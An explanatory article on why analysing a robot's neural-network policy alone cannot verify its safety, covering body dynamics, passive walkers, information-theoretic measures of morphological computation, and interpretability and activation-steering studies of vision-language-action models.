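# Verifying the safety of robots whose bodies produce part of their behavior

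## How a robot's body produces part of its behavior

A robot senses its surroundings and acts on them through motors. In most robots a program controls the motors, and in a growing number that program is a neural network, a large mathematical function that engineers train on examples or by trial and error. Verifying the safety of such a robot means showing, by proof or testing, that it will not cause certain harms, such as toppling onto a bystander or crushing a hand.

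A robot's decisions come from its neural network, but its movements also depend on its weight, its springs, the grip of its feet and the floor under them. Nothing inside the network determines these physical factors, so examining the network alone is not enough to show that the robot is safe. Robotics, control theory, machine safety and research on the inner workings of neural networks each cover part of this problem, but nobody has yet established a procedure that covers all of it.

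### The loop of policy, body and surroundings

Roboticists call the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands the *policy*. If the policy is a neural network, its *weights* are the trained numbers that determine what it computes. A *weight-level analysis* covers only the network's weights and the activity inside the network while it runs.

Some of the largest policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* (Hoffmann and Patni, 2025) describes how these systems developed between 2022 and 2024. Developers first used language models to write plans for robots, then added models that described camera images in words and models that wrote code for the movements. Passing information between these modules became a bottleneck, so developers merged them, until a single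 network such as RT-2 could turn images into actions.

Whatever its size, a policy only issues commands. A command reaches a motor, the motor pushes on a limb, the limb pushes on the floor or on an object, and the floor or object pushes back. All this changes what the sensors register, and the policy responds to the new readings. Engineers call such an arrangement a *closed loop*, and one turn of it looks like this:

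next state = f(state, policy output, body parameters)

The state is the position and speed of every relevant part of the robot and of the things around it. The body parameters are quantities such as mass, length, stiffness and friction. The function f represents the mechanics that determine how the state changes from one moment to the next, including gravity and the properties of the ground. The weights determine only how the policy output depends on the sensor readings. Someone who knew every weight exactly would still need to know the state, the body parameters and f to predict a single step.

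Zahedi and Ay (2013), in *Quantifying Morphological Computation*, write the same relation as p(w′|w, a), the probability of the next world state w′ given the present world state w and the action a. Their "world" includes the robot's own body, even its sensors and motors, and leaves only the signals to the controller. For example, a camera is part of the world, but its pixel values belong to the controller. Sensor placement therefore counts as a fact about the body, and it affects the commands as well as their results, because a policy can respond only to what its sensors pick up.

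Hoffmann and Patni criticize robots driven by large models for making little use of their bodies. The usual robot is a wheeled base or an arm with a two-finger gripper, and the network may output only a hand position, an orientation and a signal to open or close the gripper. They say the behavior in these systems is in the controller, but their criticism is about design: engineers have given the body little chance to help with the task. Analyzing the network's weights might be enough to verify safety if the controller literally produced all of the behavior, but the body still affects what the robot does. The arm has mass and its joints have friction. The signal to close the gripper also doesn't specify how hard the fingers press, which depends on the motor, the finger pads and the object between them.

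### A balancing robot with one weight

A very small policy shows the gap in numbers. Picture a robot that balances on its ankles, and treat it as a point mass m at the top of a weightless leg of length l. When it leans by a small angle, gravity pulls it further over with a torque (a turning force) of about mgl times the angle in radians, where g is 9.81 m/s². The policy answers with an ankle torque of K times the same angle in the opposite direction. K is the only weight in this policy. Adding the two torques gives

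ml² × angular acceleration = (mgl − K) × lean angle − damping

The right-hand side pushes the robot back toward upright if K is larger than mgl, but every lean grows if K is smaller. The damping term represents friction or a part of the controller that resists motion. The example assumes some damping, because without it a robot with a large enough K would sway back and forth indefinitely. If K is too small, damping slows the fall but cannot prevent it.

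If K is 60 N·m per radian, a robot with a mass of 10 kg at a height of 0.5 m stays upright, because its mgl is about 49, which is less than K. If it picks up a 4 kg parcel and carries it at the same height, mgl rises to about 69 and the robot can no longer hold itself upright. Inspecting the policy would not reveal this difference, because the policy, including its weight, has not changed. For this K and height, the maximum total mass at which the robot stays upright is just over 12.2 kg.

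A soft floor can have the same effect as the parcel. Suppose the 10 kg robot stands on a soft mat and measures its lean with an angle sensor in the ankle. As the body tips forward, the toes sink and the foot tilts with it, so the sensor registers less than the true lean. If the mat resists tilting with 240 N·m per radian, the ankle and mat act like two springs in series, with a combined stiffness of 60 × 240 / 300 = 48 N·m per radian. This is slightly less than the 49 required, so the robot falls. If the sensor is in the torso instead and measures lean from the vertical, the same policy keeps the robot standing on the same mat in this simple model.

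A more capable policy could handle a wider range of loads by estimating the load from its sensor readings and stiffening the ankle to match. Learned policies can acquire this kind of adjustment in training. The body still helps to limit the range, because motors have a maximum torque and the foot has a limited length. If the toes reach 10 cm in front of the ankle, a lean of about 11.5 degrees moves the mass past them. A robot at rest beyond that angle cannot recover using ankle torque alone, so it has to take a step or fall.

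### Two bodies that move without a controller

In the balancing example, the body only makes the policy's job easier or harder. Bodies can also produce organized movement on their own. *Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) describes the best-known example, a class of two-legged machines that walk down a shallow slope using only gravity and inertia. The test machine was essentially a pair of stiff legs with curved feet, joined at the hip. McGeer started it by hand at the top of a ramp, and after a few steps it settled into a steady walk. On a slope of 2.5 percent, it walked at 0.46 meters per second with a stride angle typical of human walking.

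This walker's gait needed no motor or controller, as people often say, but the test machine did have tiny motors. Its legs had no knees, so the motors lifted each foot to clear the ground as it swung forward. Collins, Wisse and Ruina (2001) later built a three-dimensional walker with knees and swinging arms, which did not need these motors. It stood 85 cm tall, weighed 4.8 kg and walked at about half a meter per second down a 3.1-degree slope.

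This kind of walking depends on fine details of construction. McGeer calculated that a small amount of friction in the hip makes the steady gait disappear, so the test machine had ball bearings there. Shifting the legs' centers of mass forward or back by a few millimeters noticeably changed how it felt to start the machine by hand. Many passive walkers tolerate an error of only a few percent in the starting speed of the leg they stand on.

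McGeer also calculated how the walker responds to a shove in mid-stride. It could typically absorb up to about a quarter of the blow that would topple the same machine standing still with its legs locked. Above that level, ranges of shoves it could survive alternated with ranges it could not, so it might fall at one strength and recover from a harder shove. Passing a test at one strength therefore does not guarantee that the walker would survive every gentler shove. This behavior comes entirely from the mechanics, because the walker has no control policy.

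The other standard case is a dead fish. Water flowing past an obstacle sheds eddies on alternate sides, and live trout like to hold their place in this wake. Beal, Hover and colleagues (2006) showed in *Passive propulsion in vortex wakes* that a dead trout can travel upstream in it. *Passive Energy Extraction in the Wake of Bluff Objects by Fish*, by Beal, Liao and colleagues, describes the experiment. The researchers tied a freshly killed trout, 17.8 cm long, to a cylinder about 5 cm across, using a line that held it about 20 cm downstream when taut. The eddies made the limp body sway. Once the swaying synchronized with the wake, the fish moved forward against its own drag and the line went slack. It continued into the suction zone right behind the cylinder, hit the cylinder and tumbled back downstream.

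The researchers checked whether water flowing backward behind the cylinder had carried the fish upstream. They measured the flow where the fish started and found no upstream current there at any moment. They also filmed the approach to rule out a tug from the line. The effect does not require a fish, since in the 2006 work a foil on a passive mount propelled itself upstream in a similar wake.

Live trout can hold their position in the wake of a cylinder, which the dead trout could not. Beal and colleagues compare the preferred spot to a saddle point, from which a fish that drifts forward gets sucked into the cylinder and one that drifts back must work to return. The live fish held their place with small corrective beats of the tail and fins, and the limited muscle activity in the body was mostly near the head. The body and the water therefore supplied thrust, while control kept the fish from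 hitting the cylinder. In *Trade-offs in exploiting body morphology for control*, Hoffmann and Müller (2014) warn against drawing too much from cases like the walker. They think a well-tuned body can rarely solve a task alone, and that leaving the controller out of the explanation is as serious an error as leaving out the body.

### Whether the body computes

Many researchers call this bodily contribution *morphological computation*. Morphology here covers the body's shape, mass distribution, stiffness and friction, and the placement of its sensors and motors. The name reflects the idea that a well-chosen body does work that a brain or controller would otherwise have to do. Researchers disagree about whether that work counts as computation, and their answer affects what kind of evidence they look for.

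Zahedi and Ay defend the term "morphological computation", which they use for whatever the body and environment contribute to behavior that cannot be assigned to the controller. They accept that the passive walker performs no calculation in the ordinary sense, and they call the objection a valid point of view. They reply that its makers built the walker to simulate the morphological computation in human walking, so it serves as an allegory of it. This defense is not strong, because it assumes that a human leg computes when it swings, which is the point in dispute. McGeer's paper also gives different motives, including mechanical simplicity, efficiency and the charm of a toy that walked down ramps. Zahedi and Ay's definition does not depend on this defense, because they can use information measures to quantify how much the next state depends on the present world and how much on the action,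 whatever the result is called.

In 2017, Müller and Hoffmann made the fullest case against calling what a robot's body does "computation", in *What Is Morphological Computation?*. They borrow a test from the physicist Dominic Horsman and colleagues, under which a physical system acts as a computer when someone encodes a problem in its state, lets it run and decodes an answer from its final state. A passive walker fails this test because nobody decodes an answer from it. The walking itself is the goal, and Müller and Hoffmann call it "pure physics walking". They add that a looser standard would count every physical process as computation, so the word would tell us nothing about any particular process. For example, a computer could replace the spinning governor that regulates a steam engine's speed, but that does not make the governor a computer.

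They also object to saying that the brain "offloads" work to the body, because this implies that the brain could have done the work itself. A gecko can climb glass because of the fine structure of its feet, and with ordinary feet it would fall off however large its brain was. They allow exceptions, chiefly soft bodies that researchers have deliberately used as computers.

*The body is not there to compute* (Hoffmann, 2025) restates the position more briefly. It argues that animals evolved nervous systems to compute and bodies to act robustly in the world using little energy, and that the natural way to describe a moving body is with equations for how its state changes over time, as control theory already does. However, *Softness is Something You also Need! Why Compliance Helps Control* (Bonsignorio, Barletta and colleagues, 2026) still treats morphological computation as a partial or total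 outsourcing of information processing to the body's dynamics, and applies the idea to passive walkers.

Müller and Hoffmann have the better argument about whether to call what the body does computation, but the answer matters little to a verifier. If the body does compute, part of the robot's program is in its legs, and a verifier who reads only the controller's weights misses that part. If the body simply obeys physics, some causes of the robot's behavior were never in a program at all. On either view, the 14 kg robot falls for a reason outside its controller.

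Approving a robot's body and its policy separately does not show that the two are safe together, because how well a body performs can depend on the controller driving it. Müller and Hoffmann report a simulation study by Rückert and Neumann in which a four-link pendulum had to keep its balance under disturbances. Rückert and Neumann varied the link lengths and the friction and stiffness of the joints, and trained new controllers for each version. Some bodies did well with simple controllers, but which body was best depended on the type of controller. The term "offloading" can obscure this, because it suggests a fixed amount of work that designers divide between body and policy and can check separately.

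### Claims about commands and claims about outcomes

Much confusion about what inspecting a network can prove comes from failing to distinguish safety claims about commands from safety claims about outcomes. Claims about commands cover which commands the policy will send to the motors given certain sensor readings, while claims about outcomes cover what then happens to the robot and the people near it.

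The claim "the ankle torque is 60 N·m per radian of lean" is about the balancing robot's commands. Reading the policy's single weight is enough to verify it, and it is true with or without the parcel. The claim "the robot returns to upright after a small lean" is about an outcome, and it is true at 10 kg but false at 14 kg. McGeer's walker is an extreme case because it has no policy. Any claim that its policy never issues a dangerous command is therefore trivially true, even when the walker falls forward.

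Whether a command is safe can depend on the robot's body, so a proof about the network alone is not enough. Even a command of zero torque, which stops the motors from driving the arm, can be dangerous. An arm holding a heavy box at shoulder height will drop the box or come down with it when the torque goes to zero, unless a brake or a counterweight holds the arm up.

To draw conclusions about outcomes from a claim about a robot's commands, we need a further premise about its body and surroundings. For the balancing robot, the premise might be that its total mass is below 12.2 kg, its center of mass is no higher than 0.5 m, the floor is firm, there is some damping, and the robot leans only slightly. A person can check most of these conditions with a scale and a tape measure. Few robots have such a short list of conditions, and a soft or many-jointed body may be impossible to model accurately.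 Hoffmann and Müller state that without an analytical model of the controller and body together, nobody can guarantee how the robot will perform.

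## Measuring how much of the behavior comes from the body

The parcel and the soft mat both made the balancing robot fall, though its policy stayed the same. A verifier needs to know how strongly a particular robot's body affects its behavior before deciding how far to rely on an analysis of the network. Most attempts to measure this use a recording of the robot in motion to calculate how well its commands predict what happens next. A more direct approach is to change the body and measure the effect on something that matters for safety, such as the force of a collision.

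### Two measures from information theory

Zahedi and Ay use information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about the result of a fair coin toss. In their notation, W is the current state of the world, including the robot's body, A is the robot's action, and W′ is the next state of the world.

I(W′;W|A) is the number of bits by which knowing W reduces the uncertainty about W′ for someone who already knows A. I(W′;A|W) is the number of bits that A adds for someone who already knows W. If N is the number of different states the world can be in, the two measures are

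MC_W = I(W′;W|A) / log₂ N

MC_A = 1 − I(W′;A|W) / log₂ N

MC stands for morphological computation. W′ can hold at most log₂ N bits, so dividing by this number puts both measures on a scale from 0 to 1. MC_W rises from 0 as the influence of the present world state grows, and MC_A falls from 1 as the influence of the action grows.

Very small worlds make the difference clear. Suppose the world has only two states, 0 and 1, so log₂ N is 1. The action A is also 0 or 1, and separate fair coin tosses determine W and A.

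| Rule for the next state | Bits W adds once A is known | Bits A adds once W is known | MC_W | MC_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w′ = a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| w′ = w | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| w′ = w XOR a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| w′ = a new coin toss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If a lamp follows its command, its next state matches the command (w′ = a), and by both measures none of its behavior comes from the body and surroundings. A jammed gripper stays as it was whatever the policy commands (w′ = w), so all of its behavior comes from the body and surroundings by both measures.

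XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ. A gripper with a toggle command works the same way, since command 1 opens a closed gripper and closes an open one, while command 0 leaves it alone. Neither the command nor the gripper's present position is enough to predict whether the gripper will end up open, but together they determine it. MC_W attributes the whole result to the world, and MC_A attributes it to the action. Both calculations are correct, so there is no single percentage for the body's share when body and policy act jointly. A proof that the policy sends the toggle command only at certain times would not show whether the gripper then opens or closes.

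Zahedi and Ay also consider the coin toss. MC_A gives it the maximum score because the action has no influence on the outcome, even though the body's current state has none either.

To account for joint effects, Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh (2015), in *Quantifying Morphological Computation based on an Information Decomposition of the Sensorimotor Loop*, split the information that W and A together carry about W′ into four parts. One part is available from either W or A, one only from W, one only from A, and the last, the synergistic part, only from the two in combination. The toggle gripper's single bit is entirely synergistic. I(W′;W|A) adds the synergistic part to the part that only W provides, which is why MC_W is so high for the gripper. They prefer to count only the part unique to W as the body's contribution, which makes it zero for the gripper.

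This choice suits their aim of isolating effects to which control contributes nothing. A verifier should still consider the synergistic part, because it covers cases in which the same command is safe in one state of the body and dangerous in another. The split also depends on the definition used, since researchers have proposed several ways to separate the four parts.

### Three ways to drive the same hop

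Ghazi-Zahedi, Haeufle and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating Morphological Computation in Muscle and DC-motor Driven Models of Human Hopping*, applied MC_W to a more realistic movement. Their simulated hopper is a point mass that moves only up and down on a leg 1 meter long, and the leg can push only while it touches the ground. They drove it with three different actuators:

- a model of muscle fibers, whose force depends on their length and speed in a nonlinear way, with a reflex that responds to the muscle's own force after 15 milliseconds
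- a linearized muscle, which ignores the effect of length and treats the effect of speed as a straight line
- a DC motor, whose controller forces the hopper along the path recorded from the muscle-fiber version

They tuned all three to lift the mass to 1.07 meters. Each simulation lasted 8 seconds and produced 1,000 samples per second. The world state consisted of the mass's position, velocity and acceleration. The calculation needs a finite list of states, so they divided the range of each variable into 300 bins.

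MC_W was 7.219 bits for the muscle, 4.975 for the linearized muscle and 4.960 for the DC motor, without the division by log₂ N. Ghazi-Zahedi and colleagues also tried a second measure, the mutual information between one world state and the next minus the mutual information between sensor readings and commands. It gave almost the same results, at 7.310, 5.153 and 4.990 bits.

The muscle's physical properties do seem to produce part of the behavior, but the muscle and motor versions also differed in control and mass. The muscle controllers responded to force, while the motor's controller responded to position and velocity. The motor was too small to lift the 80 kg mass of the other versions, so the researchers gave it 0.68 kg to keep the accelerations comparable. The gap of about 2.3 bits between muscle and motor therefore reflects two complete designs, including their controllers.

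The variation within a hop is more useful to a verifier than the averages. At each moment, the measure compares the probability of the next state given both the present state and the command with its probability given the command alone. A high value means that the command alone was a poor guide to the next state. During most of the flight, the three hoppers had the same values, which seemed to rise and fall with their speed. All three values dropped at landing. The motor and the linearized muscle reached their highest values only in the air. The muscle-fiber model's value rose again soon after landing and peaked while the muscle was most contracted, as the hopper moved down toward the lowest point of the hop.

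An assessor could use a plot like this to find the phases in which evidence from the weights is least useful. For the motor-driven hopper, that phase is the flight. No command can change the fall once the leg has left the ground, and after dropping 7 cm the mass lands at about 1.2 meters per second. To judge the landing, the assessor needs to know the mass, the drop height and the surface it lands on. For the muscle-driven hopper, the assessor would also examine how the muscle absorbs the landing.

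This would be a new use for a measure intended for studying movement and improving designs. It also needs a second check, because the toggle gripper has a high MC_W even though its commands matter a great deal. Before giving the weights less attention in a phase, the assessor should vary the commands during that phase and confirm that the movement hardly changes.

### What the numbers leave out

MC_W can rise because of a spring in the leg or because of the slope of the floor, since both belong to the "world". A verifier can inspect the leg but not every floor the robot will walk on.

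The assessor also chooses where to draw the boundary between the controller and the world. Haeufle, Stollenmaier and colleagues (2020), in *Morphological Computation Increases From Lower- to Higher-Level of Biological Motor Control Hierarchy*, simulated a human arm with six muscles and placed this boundary at different levels of control, from the muscle forces up to the signal that times a movement. The measured contribution was highest when only the timing signal counted as the action. Robots have similar layers. If a VLA outputs a hand position, separate motor-control software may turn it into electric currents. An assessor who treats the VLA's output as the action counts that software as part of the "world", although it is a program that someone could read. A figure for the body's share therefore means little unless the assessor states where the controller ends.

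Results in bits also depend on the number of bins. If a variable never changes during a time step and is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, its present value accounts for 6.6 bits of the next one with 100 bins and 8.2 bits with 300, although the machine is the same. Ghazi-Zahedi and colleagues recommend adding bins until the result changes little, and their results were most stable above 100. But three variables with 300 bins each give 27 million possible world states, and 8 seconds of hopping supplies only 8,000 samples. They argue that a few hops are enough because the simulation is deterministic, so the same state always leads to the same result. A real robot with noisy sensors would need far more data.

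Determinism causes a different problem for MC_A. The balancing robot's torque is always K times its lean, so the lean fully determines the command. I(W′;A|W) is then zero, and MC_A is 1 whether K is 60 or 6,000. MC_A therefore attributes all of the behavior to the body, even though the robot would fall over without its controller. Zahedi and Ay encountered this problem with a simulated pendulum whose controller corrected its speed at every step. Without sensor noise, versions of MC_A calculated from the sensor readings were close to 1, while the corresponding versions of MC_W were close to 0. They take such a disagreement as a sign that the system may be deterministic and reactive, responding directly to its sensors without using memory.

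Finally, a score in bits does not measure danger. An arm carrying a knife gets the same score as an arm carrying a foam block of the same weight if both move in the same way. The averages also weight each state by how often it occurs, so a violent movement in one time step out of 10,000 adds only 0.002 bits to the average, even if the value at that moment is 20 bits.

A calculation by Bonsignorio and colleagues shows why such averages can mislead. They added a spring to a simple model of a walker and kept the limit on its total energy. The spring left the set of possible leg angles and speeds unchanged but made low-energy states more common, reducing the leg's average energy from a half to a third of the limit. A verifier still has to plan for the most energetic state, because it remained possible.

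*Quantifying Mechanical Intelligence in Legged Robots with Information Theory* (Patterson, 2026) found a similar mismatch between MC_W and performance in a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. Rigid legs and legs with soft springs followed the commanded velocity equally well, with a median error of 0.154, but MC_W was 0.211 for the rigid legs and 0.438 for the soft ones. Patterson trained a separate policy for each design, so the difference in MC_W does not come from the bodies alone.

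Patterson also pushed the robot's lower legs with random forces and measured how much information about the push appeared in the robot's state, beyond what its past states and the current command revealed. Unlike MC_W, this measure separates the body from an outside disturbance. The result roughly followed performance across six designs, from 0.133 bits for the rigid legs to 0.044 bits for the design with the largest error. Patterson calls the whole-robot results preliminary and says firm conclusions will require many more training runs.

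*Informational Embodiment* (Pitti and colleagues, 2024) suggests that how embodied a system is may correlate with how much information flows through it. In reply, Hoffmann questions the whole approach. He argues that such measures reduce a continuous interaction of brain, body and surroundings across nested time scales to a simplified model with discrete steps. Even if the model kept everything important, he argues, information theory would offer only an indirect target for design, and measuring how well the robot does its task would be simpler.

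Patterson's method partly answers the complaint about discrete steps. It estimates information from continuous states without sorting them into bins, but it still has to assume a limit on how finely anyone can distinguish two states. The complaint about indirectness seems right as far as safety is concerned, since someone who wants to know how hard a robot hits should measure that directly. Information measures can still help decide which phases of a movement to test.

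### Changing the body and keeping the policy

The direct test holds the policy fixed, changes one property of the body and records the change in a safety quantity Q:

effect = Q(same policy, changed body) − Q(same policy, original body)

Before the test, the tester chooses a quantity Q to measure, such as the peak force of a collision, the stopping distance or the strongest push from which the robot recovers. The tester also freezes the weights and the settings of the motor-control software, and switches off learning. The original robot then goes through a fixed set of starting positions and disturbances. The tester changes one parameter, such as the friction of the feet, and repeats the set.

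For the balancing robot, Q could be the margin K − mgl, which has to stay positive. The margin is about 11 N·m per radian for the original 10 kg robot, and each additional kilogram reduces it by about 4.9, so only 1.1 is left at 12 kg. A verifier can use these figures to decide which property to control and how tightly, but couldn't do that with a body share in bits.

Changing one parameter at a time can miss failures caused by combined changes. Raising the robot's center of mass from 0.5 to 0.6 m while keeping its mass at 10 kg gives a margin of 1.1, the same as in the test at 12 kg, and the robot passes both tests. With both changes together, the margin is about −10.6 and the robot falls. The tester therefore has to test combined changes after the single ones, especially where a single change has used up most of the margin.

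If changing the parameter does not change Q, the parameter may not matter, or the policy may be compensating with more motor torque. Recording torque along with Q helps to tell these apart, because a compensating policy may be close to the motor's limit.

*Exploring the Effects of Robotic Design on Learning and Neural Control* (Powers, 2021) came close to this test with a model of a two-wheeled robot that steers toward a light. Powers tried the same 14,641 combinations of the controller's two weights on thousands of bodies that differed only in the position of two light sensors. With the sensors in the usual symmetrical position at the front, 57 controllers (0.4 percent) succeeded from all four starting arrangements, compared with 2,255 (15.4 percent) with the best asymmetrical placement. Because the controllers were the same, the difference came from the body.

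Powers recorded success at the task, but a successful controller can still be unsafe. One of the 57 successful controllers drove the robot toward the light, through it and out the other side. A safety test would have to record something else, such as the robot's speed when it reached the light.

*Muscle–tendon mechanics resolve the trade-off between energy-efficient and robust locomotion* measures recovery from a disturbance, which is closer to what a verifier needs. The researchers varied the muscle properties of a simulated hopper, released it from above its normal height and recorded how high it rose on the next hop. This shows how the body affects recovery, but the controller would have to stay the same throughout for this to test the body alone.

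Changing only one property of a real machine is harder, because new springs may also alter its weight or friction. *Role of compliant mechanics and motor control in hopping* describes this difficulty with BioBiped, an earlier two-legged robot whose spring stiffness was hard to adjust. The researchers later combined electric motors with air-filled artificial muscles so that they could change the stiffness without replacing parts. Hardware like this lets a tester vary the body while running the same policy.

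### Why a suitable body permits a smaller controller

*A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) starts from the fact that many different policies can produce exactly the same movement, because a robot's sensors cannot tell every situation apart and its joints can move only a little in one time step. In one example, an agent in a maze can be in 400 places, but its two sensors produce only 15 different combinations of readings, so its policy needs commands for only those 15 combinations.

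They turn this into a formula for the size of a controller, using a type of neural network with random elements called a conditional restricted Boltzmann machine. The network can come as close as desired to any behavior in a chosen set if

m ≥ |S| + d − 1

Here m is the number of hidden units, which sit between the inputs and outputs, and |S| is the number of different sensor readings that occur during the behavior. d is the number of independent ways the behavior can vary, given the body and its surroundings.

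Montúfar and colleagues tested the formula on a simulated six-legged robot with 48 binary inputs and 48 binary outputs. By their theory, a network that could represent every possible policy for this robot would need at least 8 × 10²⁶ hidden units. For one walking gait, they estimated |S| at 63 and d at 3, so 65 hidden units should be enough. They trained 100 networks at each size from 1 to 100 hidden units. At around 65 hidden units, the best networks walked close to as far as the target gait.

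Comparing these numbers exaggerates the body's contribution, because much of the reduction comes from requiring one gait instead of every possible policy. To arrive at 63, the researchers also discarded the rarest sensor readings, keeping 80 percent of the data. That is reasonable for reproducing a gait, but a stumble or a collision may produce the kind of rare reading they left out. The formula doesn't guarantee what a small network will command in such a case.

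A smaller network is easier to examine, but two networks that behave identically in every test on one body may behave differently on another. If a manufacturer fits longer legs or better sensors, differences between the networks that had no effect before can change the robot's behavior.

Learning can also require a larger controller than the finished behavior does. Langer and Ay (2022) simulated simple agents that had to move around a racetrack without touching the walls (*Outsourcing Control requires Control Complexity*). Agents with an accurate model of how the world responds needed almost no complexity in the controller. Agents that had to learn this model combined much more information inside the controller at first, and less once they had succeeded. When Langer and Ay cut the links between the controller's two nodes, the agents could barely learn the task. A trained robot may therefore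 have a larger network than its behavior now needs, so a verifier cannot infer from a large network that the body contributes little.

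## What reading a robot's network can and cannot establish

A verifier can learn little about the body's share of the behavior from a network's size, but the network's contents can still provide evidence. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's outputs by the calculations inside it. Researchers developed most of its methods for language models and have recently begun applying them to VLAs. They have obtained results inside the network, in simulation and on real robots, but a result from one of these settings may not hold in the next.

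### Recording, finding features and intervening

A VLA passes images and instructions through a stack of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers begin by saving these activations while the robot attempts a task. In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded activations from the part of the VLA π0.5 that generates movements. One 30-step attempt produced about 55 million numbers.

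They then look for features, which are patterns in the activations that match something a person can name, such as the height of the gripper. One tool for this is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations:

estimate = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Researchers fit the probe on some recordings and test it on others. If it predicts the gripper's height well, the activations contain that information in an easily extracted form.

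With a sparse autoencoder, no one has to choose the feature in advance. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a longer list, with nearly all entries zero, and then reconstructs the original activations from that list. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, used lists four or eight times as long as the original, with 64 entries active at a time. They searched for entries that were more active in tasks involving a particular object or movement, and found entries for 79 such concepts across five VLAs.

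Neither tool shows that the policy uses the information it represents. To test that, researchers change the activations while the robot is running and see whether its movements change. They may strengthen a feature, remove it or replace it with a recording from another task. They also make a random change of the same size as a control, since almost any large disturbance will alter what a robot does.

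Running the robot also reveals errors that measurements inside the network miss. Grant and colleagues trained some autoencoders on activations averaged over the 50 positions that represent π0.5's upcoming movements. The reconstructions accounted for more than 95 percent of the variation, but when the researchers put them back into the running policy, success in simulation fell from 89.9 to 3.3 percent. Averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

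### Steering speed and height

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) tried to control a robot through features of this kind. Some layers of a VLA add up a fixed set of vectors, each multiplied by the activation of one neuron. The researchers identified the words each vector makes more likely, chose neurons associated with words such as "fast" or "slow", and held their activations at a fixed value.

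The researchers examined ten vectors per layer by hand and found recognizable patterns about as often in the VLA π0 as in the vision-language model its developers had started from. Training on robot movements had not erased the concepts learned from text and images.

In simulation, researchers steered OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, through ten long tasks. The gripper moved 27.73 percent farther on average with the "fast" neurons active than with the "slow" ones.

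They also used a real UR5 arm, controlled by a version of π0 that they had trained further on their own recordings. In one task, the arm carried a toy penguin to a basket ten times with each setting. The "low" neurons produced the lowest carrying heights, while the "high" neurons made little difference.

In the speed test on the same arm, Häon and colleagues ran every version of the policy at once but sent only the unsteered commands to the arm. They then compared the distances between successive positions commanded by each version. Steering the "slow" neurons shortened these distances. Although a real arm was moving during the test, the result shows only that steering changed the commands. If the arm had carried out the slower commands, its camera would have recorded different images, and later commands might have changed too.

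Fixed steering can also ruin the task. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The OpenVLA model succeeded in 71.37 percent of runs without steering. Strong fixed steering reduced this to 27.37 percent when the aim was to raise the arm and to 1.8 percent when the aim was to speed it up. In one task, the steered arm lifted a mug so high that it hit the top of the microwave it was supposed to go into.

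Babu and colleagues therefore adjusted the steering during the movement. At each step they measured the error e, the difference between the target height or speed and the actual one, and set the steering strength to

strength = 4.0 × e + 0.5 × (sum of past errors) + 1.0 × (change in e)

within limits of 0 and 20. This is a standard feedback controller, known as PID. With it, success was 71 percent for height and 72.5 percent for speed. A second controller, trained by trial and error on each task, reached 73.88 and 76.12 percent.

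These figures show that the robot could still do its tasks, but they are weak evidence that the steering worked. The target speed was 30 cm per second. Averaged over the four groups of LIBERO tasks, the speed with either controller stayed within 0.1 cm per second of the unsteered 14.2. The controllers seem to have preserved success largely by steering very little. Steering had a clearer effect on another set of simulated tasks, where it raised average speed from 16.93 cm per second to 18.90 with PID and 21.38 with the trained controller, without reducing success. Babu and colleagues did not test a real robot.

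They justify using feedback by arguing that OpenVLA cannot compute the arm's speed in a single pass, because it handles each step separately and sees only the current observation. The controller therefore has to get the speed from the simulated body. A neuron associated with "slow" may shorten the commanded movements, but knowing its activation is not enough to bound the arm's speed.

### Information that does not guide the movement

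Lei and colleagues used features to make a policy, π0.5, succeed more often in unfamiliar scenes. They trained linear classifiers to tell activations in failed runs from those in successful ones, then shifted the policy's activations along the direction each classifier found. Average success on 15 simulated tasks rose from 44.4 to 66.2 percent. A real arm that had to remove a memory module from a circuit board or pull out a USB connector succeeded in 38 of 100 runs, up from 18.

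Lei and colleagues determined by trial whether to push the activations toward or away from the side that the classifier associated with failure. In five of the simulated tasks and both real ones, success rose when they pushed toward that side. They suggest that a direction may represent some factor that one task needs more of and another needs less of. They also warn that a direction that predicts failure need not cause it. A verifier who found a reliable "failure feature" and suppressed it could therefore make the robot do worse at some tasks.

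Grant and colleagues found a similar gap with instructions. They gave five VLAs instructions that were correct, empty or misleading in several ways, and trained probes to identify which kind each model had received. The probes were over 99 percent accurate on every model. But in simulation, π0.5 completed the task in 29 of 30 runs after being told *not* to do it.

The instruction did matter in some scenes. When the objects on the table made the task fairly obvious, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded without an instruction in 96 percent of runs, π0.5 in 31.6 percent and SmolVLA in none of 500. When one scene allowed several tasks, removing the instruction cut π0.5's success rate from 92.6 to 5.8 percent. So the probe results were nearly the same for policies that relied on the instruction to very different degrees. A probe that detects a nearby person could likewise be as accurate in a policy that never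 slows down for people as in one that does.

In their main experiment, Grant and colleagues recorded activations during one task and inserted them, step by step, while the policy was attempting another. They checked whether the resulting commands were closer to those for the inserted task or the attempted one, leaving out near ties. With π0.5, the commands followed the inserted task 99.6 percent of the time in 1,968 simulated runs. The rate was 52.1 percent for SmolVLA and 57.0 percent for GR00T N1.5. For GR00T, the rate was only 6.7 percent when they compared the gripper's velocity instead of the commands, so even in simulation the conclusion can depend on whether commands or movements are compared.

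The researchers repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real UR10e arm. When they inserted a block-stacking recording while the instruction was to put a toy in a bowl, the arm stacked blocks in all 26 runs. The reverse swap worked in 18 of 26. Without insertion the arm never switched tasks, and random changes of the same size produced one switch in 48 runs. They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its place in the recording. In all 50 runs the arm went to the old position, where it closed on nothing or picked up whatever was there.

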